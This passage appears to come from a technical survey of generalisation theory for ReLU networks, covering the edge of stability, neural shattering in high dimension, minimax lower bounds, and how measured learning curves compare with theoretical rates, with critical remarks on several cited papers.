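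The main example has Gaussian inputs whose standard deviations shrink like $e^{-\theta i}$ in the i-th direction. A direction with a standard deviation far below the cell side r needs only one layer of cells, so it does not increase the number of cells. With more samples the cells are smaller, so more directions need several layers, and the effective dimension grows like $\sqrt{\log n/\theta}$. For θ = 0.1 and 1.2 million samples it is about 12. With 100 coordinates, it would reach 100 only at about $10^{434}$ samples. The asymptotic rate for the ambient dimension is correct in this example, but no one could collect enough samples to observe it.

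The theorem has a similar problem, because it requires $\log\log n\le\eta\sqrt{\theta\log n}$, where η is the fraction of the exponent that the proof gives up. For θ = 0.1 and η = 1/2, this holds only beyond about $10^{1055}$ samples. The argument makes it plausible that moderate sample sizes suffice, but it gives no usable guarantee for them.

### The network in the theorem and the network that training returns

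Most upper bounds concern a network that minimises the training error exactly over a constrained class. For example, the November 2026 paper on local adaptivity trains a separate network for each query point, using only the k nearest inputs. It chooses k from the data with a Lepski-style rule, which takes the largest neighbourhood whose prediction is statistically indistinguishable from those of all smaller ones. The error at the query point then adapts to the smoothness and intrinsic dimension near that point, up to a logarithmic factor. The theory assumes that each network exactly minimises the squared training error among networks with a limited number of nonzero weights, no weight above 1 and a capped Lipschitz constant. Ordinary gradient training does not enforce any of these limits.

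The paper's motivating experiment fits networks to 1,000 samples, with σ = 0.1, of the Doppler function, a wave that oscillates faster and faster as its input approaches zero. Local networks fitted to five neighbours at a time had a median squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.023 for a single global network. But the global network shown has 16 hidden units and therefore at most 16 kinks, so it could not have followed the function's 40 peaks and troughs however it was trained. According to the paper, a larger global network would overfit where the function is smooth. Parhi and Nowak's theory suggests the opposite for a wide network at a global minimum with weight decay, because the penalty allows many kinks in one region and few in another.

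The local networks do not quite behave like exact minimisers either. Each has five hidden units, enough to fit five noisy responses exactly. Linear interpolation between noisy neighbours has an error of about $2\sigma^2/3$, or 0.007, more than twice the reported error, so something must have smoothed the fits, perhaps the Lipschitz cap or incomplete training.

Another line of work studies the networks that gradient descent can settle on, instead of the exact minimiser. Near a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum where any curvature exceeds 2/η. In practice the largest curvature often rises during training until it hovers around this value, a regime called the edge of stability. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows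 that in one dimension, networks at minima this flat reach nearly the optimal rate without weight decay or any other penalty, at least on an interval strictly inside the range of the data.

### Neural shattering

The result does not carry over to higher dimension. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study shallow ReLU networks with inputs in a ball of radius R. If no curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, then

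$$\sum_k|v_k|\,|w_k|\;g(u_k,t_k)\ \le\ \frac1\eta-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2\mathcal L},$$

where $v_k$ and $w_k$ are the output and input weights of unit k, $u_k$ is its direction, $t_k$ is its threshold and $\mathcal L$ is half the mean squared training error. Without the factor g, the left side would be the ReLU norm. With it, a unit counts for little if few data points activate it. For inputs uniform on the unit ball, g is of order $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$. In ten dimensions, a unit with its threshold at 0.9 counts about a trillionth as much as one whose hyperplane passes through the centre, up to constants.

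The lower bound uses many such units. Each is active only on a small cap of the ball,

$$\Phi_i(x)=\varepsilon^{-2}\max\big(u_i\cdot x-(1-\varepsilon^2),\,0\big),$$

and rises to height 1 at the surface. The sphere has room for about $M=\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ disjoint caps. Each $\Phi_i$ has squared norm of order $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ and contributes only $\varepsilon^{2d+2}$ to the weighted sum, so all M together contribute about $\varepsilon^{d+3}$, and the constraint never limits their height. Giving each cap a plus or minus sign produces a hypercube with no overlaps. As with bumps and waves, the bound is of order $M\sigma^2/n$ when each piece has squared norm $\sigma^2/n$. Here that means $\varepsilon^{d+1}=\sigma^2/n$, and

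$$R_n\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{2/(d+1)}\qquad(d>1).$$

In a Hölder class, bumps must get lower as they get narrower. The caps instead keep their height and move closer to the surface, so the risk is roughly the volume of the thin shell they occupy. For d = 10 the exponent is 0.18, about the same as for arbitrary Lipschitz functions.

A grid of ordinary bumps would miss this effect. A network needs units whose hyperplanes pass near a point in every direction to make a function fall off in every direction around it. Even if the point is close to the surface, most of these hyperplanes cut deep into the ball, where g is not small. A bump's norm is therefore about as large as its ordinary ReLU norm, and a bump grid gives only the dimension-free exponent $(d+3)/(2d+3)$. In one dimension there are no other directions, so Liang and colleagues can use smooth bumps, packed near the end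 of the interval, to get $n^{-1/2}$.

The rate $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ holds even for exact measurements. With σ = 1, the proof makes the caps so small that each contains about one sample on average, so a good fraction contain none. The published proof of this step misapplies a union bound, but the random-sign argument for bounded functions repairs it, because the data carry no information about the sign of an empty cap.

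The theorem is about the roughest target functions that flat networks can represent, and it does not imply that gradient descent does badly on easy targets. Liang and colleagues tested an easy target by training a network of width 2,048 on 512 samples of a linear function of ten variables, with noise variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the data while its weights stayed large, a pattern they call neural shattering. The network's mean squared error was 1.105, apparently measured against the noiseless target at the training inputs, so it had memorised the noise. With weight decay the error was 0.055, and ordinary linear regression would have had about 0.02.

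So a large step size does not replace weight decay in high dimension, and flat minima give no dimension-free guarantee for networks trained without weight decay. The size of weight decay's effect is less certain, because the run that used it also had a much smaller step size, 0.01. The paper's upper bound for flat networks also shrinks very slowly with sample size, with exponent $(d+3)/(2d^2+6d+3)$, or about 0.05 in ten dimensions. It assumes that the network fits every response at least as closely as the true function does, which is a much stronger condition than a low average training error.

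### Worst cases and ordinary data

Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound on the average error over the hypercube, so a random pattern of bumps is already hard to estimate. This partly answers the common complaint that the hard targets in minimax theory are artificial. But the pattern becomes finer as n grows, and a real target does not change with n. For a fixed target, the error can fall much faster than the minimax rate, as it does when the true function is itself a network of modest size.

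The rate depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the target. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, extend the shattering analysis to inputs that are uniform in direction and fall within ε of the sphere with probability about $\varepsilon^\alpha$. The uniform distribution on the ball has α = 1. They prove that any estimate of the true error from the data is off by at least about $n^{-2\alpha/(d-1+2\alpha)}$ for some networks satisfying the weighted norm constraint. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 0.53 for α = 5 and 0.02 for α = 0.1.

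When the inputs lie on the sphere, a flat loss does not prevent overfitting. For any n distinct points on the sphere, some network with at most n units fits all the responses exactly, and the largest curvature of its loss is at most $1+(D^2+2)/n$, where D bounds the responses. The construction gives each data point its own cap of the sphere. With 1,000 samples and D = 3, gradient descent could stay at such a network with any step size up to 1.97. Hence no useful bound on the error of flat networks can hold for every input distribution.

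Low-dimensional data are much harder to shatter. If the inputs lie on a few $m$-dimensional balls, the gap between the true and the training error of a flat network is at most of order $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, up to logarithms, whatever the ambient dimension. On each ball, only the projection of a unit's weights onto the ball's $m$ dimensions matters, so the other directions of the ambient space don't help isolate points. On a line segment ($m = 1$), a cap is an interval at one end.

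The experiments are consistent with this. In 50 dimensions with noise variance 1, the same training recipe gave an error against the noiseless target at the training inputs of 1.02 for data on the sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. On the sphere most units fired on less than 10% of the data, while on the lines many fired on 10% to 40%. Another test used the same function to generate responses for either 30,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits or Gaussian vectors. Gradient descent soon interpolated the Gaussian data but showed little overfitting on the images for tens of thousands of steps. At least for these networks, ordinary data can be much easier to learn from than the worst case.

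A follow-up, *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), studies groups of examples whose gradients reinforce one another. An easily isolated group comes under the influence of the edge of stability only if its combined gradient also stays aligned with a direction whose curvature is near the limit. The network may then represent the group with a shared feature instead of a separate unit for each point, so a unit that fires on few inputs need not be memorising noise.

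### Measured learning curves

If the minimax rate governed a network's error, a plot of log error against log n would have the predicted slope. Experiments that compare the measured and predicted slopes seem to be rare, and such comparisons are hard to interpret. A steeper slope than predicted does not contradict the minimax rate, since a fixed target can be easier to learn than the worst one in the class. A shallower slope may only mean that n is still too small.

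Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on a sine wave with one, three, five or seven jumps. They trained a network with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units with Adam, using noise standard deviations from 0 to 0.5 and 20 repetitions per setting. For functions with smoothness r between the jumps, their theorem predicts an error of order $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$ up to logarithms, which for large r means a log-log slope close to −1. They judge the measured slopes consistent with this, but the test is not very demanding. Even without noise, uncertainty about where each jump lies between neighbouring samples gives an error of order 1/n. The network also kept the same 16,769 weights at every sample size, whereas the theorem requires a size that grows with n.

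The neural-shattering experiments of Liang and colleagues compare slopes across dimensions for a linear target, with n from 32 to 512 and each point the median of five runs. Without weight decay, the slope flattens quickly as the dimension grows, to about −0.1 in five dimensions, so sixteen times as much data reduces the error by only a quarter. With weight decay, it stays steeper than −0.5. The minimax exponent for the ReLU variation class in five dimensions is 0.62, but a linear function has ReLU norm zero, and linear regression would learn it at the rate 1/n. The slope of −0.1 is close to the exponent 0.096 in the upper bound for flat networks, but this may be a coincidence because the bound is for much harder targets. In the follow-up, data on 20 lines gave nearly the same slope in ambient dimensions 10 and 500, as the theory predicts.

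In the image experiments of Golestaneh and colleagues, which included both fully connected and convolutional networks, the results fit $1/\sqrt n$ better than 1/n. This is consistent with the ReLU variation class, whose exponent is 0.501 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but equally consistent with the compositional and low-dimensional explanations, so the experiments do not single out a class. The free constant in each fitted curve also makes nearby exponents hard to tell apart.
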